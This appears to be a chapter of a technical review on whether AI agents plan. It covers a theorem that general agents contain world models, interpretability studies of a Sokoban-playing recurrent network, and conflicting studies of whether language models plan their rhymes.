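The theorem says that for n > 1, the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of each probability P, with

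|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 at n = 51 and 0.053 at n = 201. A much worse agent can still yield an accurate model if it can handle deeper goals. With δ = 0.9, the error is again at most about 0.105 at n = 451.

The agent needs to know much less about rare events. If P = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the limit on the error at n = 201 is slightly more than 0.01, so the estimate could be zero. If P is 0 or 1, the limit is zero, because an agent with any failure rate below 1 can't choose an impossible outcome over a certain one.

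### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose we want to know how often the sticky door opens. We give the robot the goal of either stepping left now and then having the door open on at most k of the next ten pushes, or stepping right now and then having it open on more than k. The robot's first step commits it to one of these options. If the door opens 30% of the time, the robot's chances of achieving the goal are as follows.

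| k | Chance of at most k openings (step left) | Chance of more than k (step right) | Better first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

A perfect agent switches from right to left at k = 3, the median number of openings. We can estimate P as 3/10 from where the switch happens, without knowing the chances in the table. We only need to see the robot's first step for each k, so we don't have to watch it push the door.

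An agent with δ = 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because at k = 2 a chance of 0.38 is below 90% of 0.62. With δ = 0.5, it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, and our estimate could be from 0.2 to 0.4. More pushes give a finer estimate. Each push adds two subgoals (pushing the door, then getting the required result) and the first step adds one, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition function.

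Richens and colleagues also proved that no procedure can narrow down any of the probabilities from the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes. If every goal has to be achieved right after the first action, a perfect agent needs to know only which action is most likely to produce each outcome. If it steps left to get some outcome, we learn that left is at least as good as right, but both actions might produce the outcome almost always or almost never. The either-or goals avoid this problem by making the agent compare the chance that something happens often with the chance that it doesn't.

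The older *good regulator theorem* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) has a similar weakness. People often cite it as proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. According to Richens and colleagues, it shows only that, under strong assumptions, the controller's policy is deterministic, which is also true of a policy that takes the same action in every state.

### Recovering models from trained agents

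Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each amount of random experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps, and then queried them with goals of increasing depth. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Steps of experience | Maximum depth 10 | Maximum depth 50 | Maximum depth 200 |
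|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.073 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents, because they failed completely at some goals. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate models from those with the most experience, which suggests that good average performance may be enough.

However, these agents were model-based. Each one had estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used those estimates to choose its actions. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from behaviour when the agent has one, but not that model-free agents have one. The remaining errors at depth 200 probably come mostly from the agents' own estimates. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from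 100 trials gives a typical error of about 0.03.

### Assumptions and extensions

The original theorem assumes that

- the environment is finite and its probabilities don't change over time;
- the agent can get from any state to any other;
- the agent sees the full state; and
- the agent never chooses at random.

Blocksworld satisfies the second assumption, but Sokoban doesn't, because some pushes can't be undone.

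Two papers from 2026 relax the last two assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows agents that choose at random, but only if δ is below 0.5. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin for every either-or goal succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, yet nothing can be learned from its choices. The error limit is also looser, at about 0.079 instead of 0.053 for P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 100 attempts (depth 201). However, Cifuentes shows that simpler goals are enough, such as "either the door opens on the next r pushes, or it stays shut on the next s".

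Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state, or none of it. Such an agent can pick the likelier option with its first step and then move at random. Because it can get from any state to any other and the goal has no deadline, it will eventually make all the required attempts by chance, though it may not know that it has. Cifuentes points out that the only "reasoning" happens at the first step, and adds that the result might fail if the agent were penalised for taking time. The result does fail in some cases where the goals concern what the agent observes rather than the hidden states.

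The same strategy works when the agent sees everything, so the theorem's link with planning is weaker than "goals of depth 201" suggests. The goals in the proof don't need a long plan, because they repeat the same two subgoals 100 times, and these subgoals don't conflict as those in the three-block problem do. The goals mainly test whether an agent can tell which of two results is more likely, so it isn't very surprising that an agent that does this well for every transition carries information about all of them. An agent with a low failure rate on *all* goals of that depth would need to do much more, but the proof doesn't use those further abilities.

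Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, also object that this class of goals "feels unnatural". They study an agent that maximises a single reward, which is more usual in reinforcement learning. If all possible transition functions are equally likely beforehand, learning the agent's best policy gives exactly N log₂ m bits of information about the environment, where N is the number of states and m the number of actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas specifying the exact transition probabilities would generally take infinitely many. So an agent with one goal needs some information about its world, but far from all of it. Writing the policy down as a table also takes N log₂ m bits. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about what form the information takes inside the agent.

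Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that agents do well on average. For agents that don't see the full state, he asks how well we can infer their predictions of future observations from their choices. Simple bets on whether an event will happen show only whether its chance is above or below 50%. Offering a lottery ticket as the alternative allows a more precise estimate. If an agent bets on the event when the ticket's chance of winning is 65% or less, but takes the ticket when that chance is 75% or more, the event's chance is about 70%.

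Nayebi also considers two histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite bets, each with high confidence, and concludes that if an agent bets well after both, its memory must differ between them. This is closer to a claim about inner structure than the original theorem is, but it applies only to differences that the tests cover.

### Containing a model and using one

Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, but does not show "its specific use (e.g. for planning)". The version in the conference proceedings is titled *General agents need world models*, but "contain" fits the result better than "need", which suggests that the agent relies on the model when it chooses.

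A table can contain a model in this sense, and it needn't be very large for the goals in the proof. The 20-state test environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. Goals of depth 51 allow 25 attempts, and 25 either-or goals are enough to find the switch for each probability, so the table has to store 50,000 first steps. After the first step, the agent only has to keep returning to the right state and repeating the right action, which takes about 400 more entries for directions between states. If an engineer fills in these entries correctly, the table does as well on these goals as any agent could.

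We can estimate the probability of one transition by reading its 25 entries and seeing where the answer switches. The entries therefore contain that information, but using the table only involves looking up a row, not predicting or comparing anything. The theorem would also apply to a table for *all* composite goals of depth 51, though such a table would be impossibly large for the same reason as Block's machine, since the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with depth.

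A blog post about the paper by Harwood and colleagues, *How much information does an optimal policy contain*, illustrates the point with a mouse that has learned that yellow boxes contain cheese and blue boxes are empty. Someone who knows that the mouse always finds the cheese can learn where the cheese is by watching the mouse chew through a yellow box. Something inside the mouse must correspond to the fact that yellow boxes contain cheese, but it could be a habit of chewing yellow things. According to the post, information in an agent's actions therefore falls far short of a structure worth calling a world model.

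A system can also have a perfect model and plan badly, like the Sokoban program that looks only five moves ahead. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, report a similar case with a simulated robot arm that had to stack three blocks. They gave the search program a perfect model, a limited search budget and a separate guide to which actions were feasible in each situation. The search failed badly when the guide was wrong. Khetarpal and colleagues, who include Richens, also proved a version of the theorem in which agents with a limited range of aims need only a partial model that covers the relevant actions.

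*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) distinguishes a world model, which describes how states change, from a planner, which queries the model to choose actions for a given objective. Many planners can use the same model, and a program that predicts video may have no planner.

A system can also use a model in several ways. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes planning when an action is due, practising in simulation to improve a policy, and acting directly through a learned policy. The first is decision-time planning, and the second is background planning.

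Changing one fact can help to show whether an agent uses its model. Suppose the sticky door jams for good. An agent that consults a model when it chooses has to update only one probability, and its choices should then change for every goal that depends on the door, including goals it hasn't attempted since. In the table, someone would have to correct every entry that is now wrong. With 25 pushes, these include the seven for k = 0 to 6, where the listed action is still to step right and bet on more than k openings, and any directions that lead through the door. The revaluation tests on people used the same idea, but changed the task rather than the stored fact. Researchers can also edit the stored fact directly if they can find it, as they have partly managed to do with the transition model in a Sokoban network.

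### What each side can take from the theorem

The theorem gives defenders of a capacity criterion a good answer to the worry that a system could have very general abilities while knowing nothing about its world, because it rules this out for environments and goals of the right kind. It also shows how to make the criterion precise, with composite goals of depth n as the tasks and 1 − δ, relative to the best possible agent, as the standard for success. But a high score on an ordinary benchmark doesn't show that a system meets the theorem's conditions, because benchmarks rarely include either-or goals about how often something will happen.

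The theorem partly supports defenders of a process criterion. It establishes that a sufficiently general agent has information about what its actions lead to, which is necessary for predicting consequences. If planning required only this information, the two criteria would largely agree about such agents. But all the process definitions compared earlier require more, such as a plan that guides the agent's actions or a comparison of alternatives, and the theorem establishes neither. The 50,400-entry table is a counterexample to the inference that a system simulates the future because its choices encode a world model.

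Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. Their theorem applies however an agent was trained, so it doesn't imply that engineers have to build in a world model. A model-free agent that became general enough would have learned the information such a model contains during training. Whether it also used that information to look ahead would depend on what training had produced inside it, and its choices on the goals in the proof wouldn't be enough to tell.

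## What was found inside a network that behaved as if it planned?

The theorem about general agents does not show whether a model-free agent uses its knowledge of the world to look ahead. Finding out requires examining the agent's internal computation. Several teams have done this with the type of Sokoban network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, so we can compare an early verdict based on behaviour with what these teams later found inside.

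### The verdict from behaviour

The network's memory has the same layout as the game board. Each square has its own set of numbers, which change at every update in response to the board and to the numbers on neighbouring squares. The network has three such layers and runs through them three times before each move, for nine rounds of computation. It also carries its memory over to the next move. Guez and colleagues call this model-free design a *deep repeated ConvLSTM*, or DRC.

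They tested whether it could do three things:

- *Handle unfamiliar situations.* The network solved 99% of the easiest test levels. With seven boxes instead of the four it had trained on, it lost only 3.5% in performance.
- *Learn from little data.* After training on only 10,000 levels, it did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on those it had practised. The gap for a smaller version was 33.5 points.
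- *Use extra thinking time.* When the researchers made it wait for up to ten steps before its first move, its success on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%.

The comparison with an agent called I2A counts against the expectation that process and capacity go together. I2A simulates moves with an explicit model, so it plans by the strictest process criterion. But it solved only 84% of the easiest levels, and in an earlier study its performance fell by 34% when it faced seven boxes.

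Of the three tests, thinking time is probably the most informative about process, because a system can gain from a wait only if its computation continues from one move to the next. The 24-row table, for example, would give the same answer however long it waited. Good play on new levels doesn't require such computation, since a large network with no memory of earlier steps solved 96% of the easiest levels.

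Even so, the gain shows only that the network was still doing useful computation. Information in the DRC travels mostly from square to square, so the network might need a few extra updates just to represent where everything is.

### Plans that a simple probe can read

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC and looked for plans in its activity. For each square, a probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box from there and, if so, in which direction. The predictions trace routes for the boxes when drawn on the board as arrows. The probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

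Bush and colleagues used similar probes on another DRC. To check that the probes weren't solving the puzzle themselves, they trained the same kind of probe on the board instead of the network's activity, and it did far worse. Their main probes were also simple, with only 160 adjustable numbers, and read the activity at a single square.

Applying the probes after every update showed how plans formed. In one level, the early plan was to push a box down a corridor where the player would have blocked its own way to another box. A few updates later, the plan had changed to a longer route for the box. In other levels, the plan was at first to push two boxes to the same target, and then one of them was redirected.

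They also changed the walls during play. In all five examples where a new wall blocked the planned route, the plan changed to avoid it. When removing a wall opened a shorter route, the plan changed in three of five examples. These are illustrations on handmade levels, so we can't infer from them how often the network revises a bad plan.

A test with corridors gives more systematic evidence. Here is a small level of the kind they used:

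```
##########
#  #######
#@$.   $.#
#  #######
#  #######
##########
```

Pushing the nearer box right puts it on a target immediately, but the box then blocks the corridor, and the player can never reach the other one. The player should instead go up and around, push the nearer box down out of the way, and put the far box on a target first.

Bush and colleagues built 80 such levels for each of four corridor lengths, from 2 to 14 squares. The agent needed no extra thinking steps to solve at least half of the levels with the shortest corridors, and three extra steps to solve at least half of those with the longest. In the examples with long corridors, probes showed the agent's planned path growing backwards from the far box. When the path reached the entrance, the plan for the nearer box changed. The probe results matter because the step counts alone would also fit a network that is slow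 to register distant objects.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network sometimes gains extra time to compute by walking in a small circle without touching a box, although every step slightly reduces its reward. They counted 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels, and most began within the first five steps. When they forced the network to wait six steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. The plan they could read from the network also improved faster during cycles than at comparable moments outside them.

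This pacing in circles is a problem for capacity tests that count wasted moves, because it would lower the network's score even though it seems to help the network avoid mistakes it can't undo.

### Redirecting the agent

To test whether the plans affect the agent's moves, Bush and colleagues made 200 levels where the player can take a short or a long path to the boxes, and another 200 where the player can push one box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short option.

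The researchers then edited the network's activity. On the squares of the short route, they added the pattern that the probe associates with "never". On the first square of the long route, they added the pattern for the appropriate direction. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar size.

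| Layer edited | Player's path | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The controls worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between random patterns. Disturbing the short route may sometimes be enough to divert the agent. The real patterns might also have worked partly by making the short route look blocked, since edits to the player's path succeeded much less often without the "never" patterns.

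Another experiment is harder to explain in this way. The agent solved none of 200 corridor levels without extra thinking time. Writing in the missing part of the plan, such as a step into the corridor, let it solve levels it otherwise failed, without the extra time.

Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change the direction of individual pushes in 24,000 situations from hard levels. They succeeded 49.3% of the time on average, and at least one of the three alternative directions worked in 82.5% of situations. Many of the failed changes would have trapped the box. The network seems to have overridden them, which is a sign that it evaluates moves before making them.

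### How the network builds a route

Probes and interventions show that a plan exists and affects behaviour, but not how the network produces the plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism from the network's connections.

The network's memory consists of 96 *channels*, each holding one number per square. The team inspected all of them and found that 59 store routes, which can be read without a probe. In a channel for "right", a high number on a square means that the agent will push a box right from there or move right itself.

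The network builds routes for the boxes roughly as follows:

1. *Start.* The sight of a box or a target activates the first piece of a route, leading away from the box or towards the target.
2. *Extend.* Some connections copy the activity one square further in the same direction, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Weaker connections let a route turn a corner.
3. *Stop and prune.* Obstacles produce negative activity, which stops a route. The connections that extend routes can also carry this negative activity back along a failed one and erase its last few steps, so an alternative can emerge.
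4. *Choose.* If routes leave a box in different directions, each suppresses the others until the strongest is left.

On the original nine-square Sokoban level, the box can reach the target by going right and then down, or down and then right. The team built a larger level with the same kind of choice. Both routes were active in the network at first, but one suppressed the other within two steps. When the team cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

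They also tested the pruning. In one level, a route ran into a wall, and the negative activity there made the network abandon that route and find another. When they forced that activity to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

To test whether the 59 route channels matter for play, they erased what these channels had carried over from the previous step. The network's success rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. The number of channels explains only part of the difference, since doing this to 37 randomly chosen route channels still lowered the success rate by 41.3%.

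Some channels store moves that the network will make much later. If one box has to move right across a square and another must later move down across it, a long-term channel holds the second push until the first is done. The network can therefore represent the order of pushes that would otherwise conflict, which helps to explain how it coordinates subgoals.

The account is incomplete. The team couldn't interpret 21 channels and doesn't know what determines when the network switches from one box to another. Moving the player by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

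### Is it search?

The network clearly meets the loosest process definition of planning. It has a causally represented plan, because simple probes can read its future moves from its activity and editing that activity changes the moves. It also meets the three conditions of Bush and colleagues. Evaluation was the weakest part of their case because the evidence was mainly examples of plans that improved, but the pruning mechanism makes that part much stronger.

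It is more doubtful that the network deliberates explicitly with a forward model. The connections that extend a route encode where a push takes a box, and the negative activity at walls rules out some impossible pushes. Together these form part of a transition function. But the network doesn't generate a complete next state and simulate onwards from it, as MuZero's search does with its learned model. It works more like the spacetime attractor that Jensen and colleagues proposed for the prefrontal cortex, whose connections also encode the possible moves and in which rival paths compete.

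Whether the network searches is the hardest question to settle. Bush and colleagues describe its algorithm as "resembling parallelized bidirectional search". Textbook *bidirectional search* explores forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two meet. Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded in 2024 that the network doesn't search. They also found no representation of each plan's value, and no correlation between the thinking time a level needed and the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examines on it. The 2025 study then found rival routes that are active at the same time and a mechanism that selects one of them, both of which had seemed to be missing.

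Three differences from textbook search might still count against the network.

First, the network extends many routes at once, whereas a standard search program handles one position at a time. This difference shouldn't matter, because a program that divides the same work among many processors is still searching.

Second, the network extends routes for individual boxes, not states of the whole board. But a plan can leave things out, as we saw with the box-only model, and the network does resolve some conflicts between boxes.

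Finally, the network doesn't clearly choose the route with the highest value. Taufeeque and colleagues gave it two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7. It settled on the longer route when both lacked two squares, but on the shorter one when the longer lacked three and the shorter still lacked two. The network usually takes short routes because they tend to connect first, not because it compares their lengths.

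If search requires choosing the plan with the highest value, this result is evidence that the network doesn't search. But that requirement would also count against the simulating program described at the start, a standard example of search that finds short solutions by trying shorter sequences first, without scoring them.

It seems reasonable to call this search, though of a limited kind. The network tries routes in its memory before the player moves, and drops some of them because of where they would lead. It keeps no list of untried options that would let it establish that a level has no solution. One could object that water poured into a maze would then count as searching too, since it spreads along every open path and the current ends up on a route to the exit. But the water has to flow through the real maze to get there.

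### From one network to others

The network behaved as if it planned, and by most of the process definitions it did. This is some evidence that a system with the abilities also has the process, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often this holds. If only half of the networks that pass such tests planned internally, the first one examined would still have had an even chance of doing so.

The DRC was also a favourable case. Its memory is laid out like the board, it updates that memory repeatedly, and information passes mostly between neighbouring squares. Sokoban also suits the DRC, because boxes and targets are obvious places for routes to start and end. Bush and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

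Researchers have extended the findings slightly. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main structures in four more DRCs trained from different random starting points. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a network without memory between moves. They also report preliminary results from a DRC that plays a version of Pac-Man.

In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) applied the probes to two Sokoban agents with a modified design. The four-layer agent began with more complete plans than the two-layer agent, but the two-layer agent caught up over the next few moves, and they performed almost equally well. This suggests that an agent with fewer layers can compensate by spreading its planning over several moves. But these agents still resemble the original, and nearly all the evidence comes from Sokoban.

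The best support for inferring process from behaviour may come from the DRC's training. Bush and colleagues saved 50 versions of the network at regular intervals early in training. The versions that gained more from extra thinking time tended to have plans that probes could decode more accurately. So testing how much a network gains from extra time tracks its inner plan to some extent, at least within one training run. The test can't be applied to the chess network that learned from Stockfish, because that network does a fixed amount of computation for each legal move and extra time would make no difference.

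### If nobody had found a plan

If the probes had found nothing, someone who holds a process criterion might have concluded prematurely that the network doesn't plan. A recent test of AI agents as researchers illustrates this problem. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave groups of AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked them to find out whether it forms plans. The groups had no web access and weren't told what Bush and colleagues had found.

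The most successful system recovered an average of 8.33 of the original paper's 11 findings, but not the bidirectional planning. Two other systems, built on some of the same language models, recovered between 6% and 19% of the findings, and almost nothing about how the network's plans form or affect its behaviour. According to Du and Chung, these two seem to have made poor early choices about what to probe for.

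Interventions can fail for similar reasons. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the activity that their probe for the player's movements read, but this redirected the player in only 20.7% of cases, even counting the best of several attempts. Directly editing the route channels for those movements, as in the 2025 study, worked in 53.2% of cases. According to that study, the probes had also picked up activity that accompanies the plan without driving it.

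A negative result would be much stronger if it came with another explanation of the network's success. For example, researchers might find a set of rules of thumb that accounts for the network's moves without representing any future ones, and show that disabling those rules ruins its play. The network would then fail a process criterion for planning but still meet a capacity criterion, because the finding wouldn't change which levels it can solve.

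Both sides would still want to know about the rules, because knowing them would help predict where the network might fail. Understanding the DRC's actual mechanism has already helped in this way. Tests had shown that the network could solve simple zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 squares but no larger, however long it waited. Taufeeque and colleagues found that on large boards the activity fades as a route gets longer. When they multiplied the strength of the connections that maintain and extend routes by 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25 without further training.

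## Why do studies disagree on whether language models plan their rhymes?

Unlike the Sokoban network, language models have no memory laid out like a game board. They produce text one token at a time, and it isn't obvious where they would store a plan or whether producing text requires one. Several teams have looked for plans in the same small task, completing a rhyming couplet, and their conclusions seem to contradict each other.

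A model given the first line of a couplet could write the second in two ways. It could *improvise*, writing whatever follows naturally and looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. Or it could choose a rhyme first and write a line that leads up to it. Either method can produce a good couplet.

### The carrot and the rabbit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave their model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers used an auxiliary network to break down the model's activity into *features*, patterns that each tend to respond to one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

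When the researchers then suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words before the rhyme changed too. Suppressing both "rabbit" and "habit" while adding a feature for "green" affected the rhyme only when they did it at the line break. In a sample of 25 poems, adding the features for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time.

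Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, notes that the Anthropic team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. The auxiliary network may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. Haiku is proprietary, so outsiders can't check. Later studies have therefore used models that anyone can download.

### Looking for a particular word

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* turns the Anthropic findings into a definition. A model that is about to write one token is planning for a later token if it has a feature that

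- *encodes the later token*, which means that the token is among those the feature promotes most strongly; and
- *influences the tokens before it*, which means that suppressing the feature changes the next token and at least one token after that, and removes the later token from the output.

The team gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters. The model produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no group of features met both conditions at any point in the line. Features that promote "habit" began to matter only at the last word, where the model seemed to combine cues about sound with cues about compulsion, such as "had to grab". The team's working hypothesis is that the model improvised.

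The same model sometimes plans by this definition when it writes code. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python because indexing starts at 0. When the model was about to write a comma, a feature was already promoting the "1" needed several tokens later. When the team suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

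This definition is strict. It can't be used to decide whether a model planned if the later word already appears in the prompt, or if the intervention turns the output into nonsense. Because it requires a particular word, it could also exclude a model that has settled only on a sound.

### Steering towards a sound

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, looked for plans to use a particular sound. They divide planning into two stages. In *forward planning*, the model represents something it will write later, such as a rhyme. In *backward planning*, it uses that representation to choose the words that lead up to it. They looked for evidence of both stages in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

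Their main method was *steering*, an intervention that adds a fixed pattern to a model's activity. To change a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", for example, they calculated

v = 1.5 × (average activity for lines that rhyme with "pain" − average activity for lines that rhyme with "sick").

They measured both averages at the end of the first line. To steer the model on a new poem, they added v at a single token in that same position. In most models, the new rhyme then appeared about as often as the original rhyme did without steering. The middle of the second line often changed too. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering, and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards rhymes in "-ight".

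To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second line, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. If the model had written the second line to lead up to a rhyme, its remaining words should still suggest a suitable one. All the models chose words from the right rhyme family more often than chance, and steered lines gave similar results. Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal in language models with at least a billion parameters.

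The steering results are weaker evidence of planning than they look, because the only place where steering worked in every model was the last word of the first line. A writer who improvises the second line might look back at the first only when they need a rhyme. If someone had changed "brick" to "rain" by then, the rhyme would change even though the writer had planned nothing. Steering at the last word may work in the same way.

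The fill-in test is better evidence, since a system that improvises wouldn't be expected to choose earlier words that favour the rhyme. Topic could still explain part of the result. A couplet about darkness makes "night" a likely ending with or without a plan, and a pattern averaged over lines that end in "night", "light" and "bright" may partly reflect that topic.

Steering towards a particular word worked less well. When Maar and colleagues tried to make a line end in "light" or "night", they changed the chance of the target word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. These models seem to settle on a sound more firmly than on a word. If smaller models do the same, a search for particular words would probably find nothing in Gemma-2-2B.

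### Does the line lead up to the rhyme?

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) also requires both stages. It defines a model as planning if an internal representation of a later word or concept causes the model both to produce that word and to write a context in which the word fits.

An example shows why the first condition isn't enough. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation would stop it from naming the city. But the next word, "is", would be the same for any city, so the model hasn't worked back from its goal. Reading a future word with a probe is even weaker evidence of planning. A probe could predict the later outputs of a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though that program doesn't need to plan.

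Their simplest task requires planning one word ahead. In "Someone who handles financial records is", the right continuation is "an" only because "accountant" comes next. They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a", and only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Disabling the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely, and making them five times as strong helped models that had failed. Planning on this task therefore grows with scale.

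In the couplets, by contrast, the larger Qwen-3 models begin the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, certain features cause the model to retrieve the sound it needs to rhyme with from the end of the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen intervened on the sound features there to change the rhyme, the largest model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhymes.

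They next checked whether the rest of the line had adapted to the new rhyme. They took lines written with and without the intervention, removed the last words, and had the model complete both kinds while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme equally often in both, so the lines written with the intervention led up to the rhyme no better than those written without it.

This seems to contradict Maar and colleagues, who also tested Qwen3 models and found backward planning in all of them. But the two tests differ in sensitivity. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the second could suggest a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer, which gave the model another source for the rhyme and could have hidden a small contribution from the middle of the line. However, a result above chance in Maar and colleagues' test may reflect only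 a small contribution. Hanna and Ameisen rule out only strong backward planning, and the results for their larger models leaned towards backward planning. In a few of these models' lines, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". The middle of the line probably favours the rhyme slightly. If so, the dispute is partly about how large that effect must be to count as backward planning.

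### Readable at the line break, but rarely used

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) distinguishes information that is present in a model from information that the model uses. A position in the text has a *planning-compatible representation* if a probe can read the coming rhyme there much better than elsewhere. It is a *causally active planning site* if replacing the model's activity there with activity from a poem with a different rhyme makes the model switch to that rhyme.

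One study covered 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes predicted the rhyming word better from the line break than from the first token of the new line. This advantage tended to grow with model size, and in Gemma-3 it rose from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. Probes trained on ordinary text predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies, so the models seem to store information when writing couplets that they don't normally store.

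Ma and Rui then replaced the activity. For example, they took the activity from a poem whose first line ended in "fear" and put it into the same poem with its first line ending in "fright". The table shows how often the second line rhymed with the substituted word when they replaced the activity in all layers at once.

| Model | Replaced at the last word of the first line | Replaced at the line break |
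|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. About halfway through its layers, control over the rhyme shifts from the last word to the line break. Five *attention heads*, components that move information from one token to another, account for about 90% of the effect. The percentages are rough because they come from five pairs of poems with 20 completions each, but the difference between this model and the others is too large to be noise. Size alone can't explain it, since the Llama model is more than twice as big.

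Ma and Rui suggest that a model may store a rhyme at the line break without using it there, simply because the line break collects information from the word before it. Later tokens can still get the sound from the original word, so they don't need the copy at the line break.

Jacopin repeated the Anthropic intervention on four small models (0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters). The intervention again worked at only one position, but that position was at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyme, where it can directly make the model output the chosen word. Adding a word's features at the line break made that word the *first* word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples and left the rhyme unchanged.

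Jacopin had selected features because they promote a word's output, so the test could have missed a plan stored in some other form. A further experiment avoided this problem by replacing all the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin treats the results as a limit on how far the Anthropic finding generalises, not as a refutation, since Haiku is a much larger model.

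### Disagreements of fact and of definition

| Study | What it looked for | Models | Verdict on couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 study | A rhyme word represented at the line break that shapes the line | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Plans, at least in some poems |
| *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* | A feature for a particular later word that also changes the words before it | Gemma-2-2B | Improvises |
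| Maar and colleagues | A rhyme that researchers can steer from the first line, and a second line that leads up to it | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | All plan |
| Hanna and Ameisen | A representation that causes both the rhyme and a context that suits it | Five Qwen-3 models, 0.6 to 14 billion | Plan forward, with little backward planning |
| Ma and Rui | A rhyme stored at the line break that controls the output | 14 models, 0.6 to 70 billion | Only Gemma-3-27B plans there |
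| Jacopin | The same as in the Anthropic study | Four models, 0.6 to 2.6 billion | No plan found at the line break |

The studies' findings agree more than these verdicts suggest. Maar and colleagues also tried steering at the line break, which had a marked effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. This fits Ma and Rui's results, since they didn't test Gemma2. Both teams could change the rhyme in most models by intervening on the last word of the first line. No study has found a model with fewer than 9 billion parameters that clearly relies on a rhyme stored at the line break.

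Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a rhyme's dependence on the last word of the first line counts as planning. Maar and colleagues treat this as forward planning. Under Ma and Rui's definition, the last word would strictly be a planning site too, but they describe such models as simply conditioning on the rhyme word. Their description seems better, because a pure improviser's rhymes would depend on that word in the same way.

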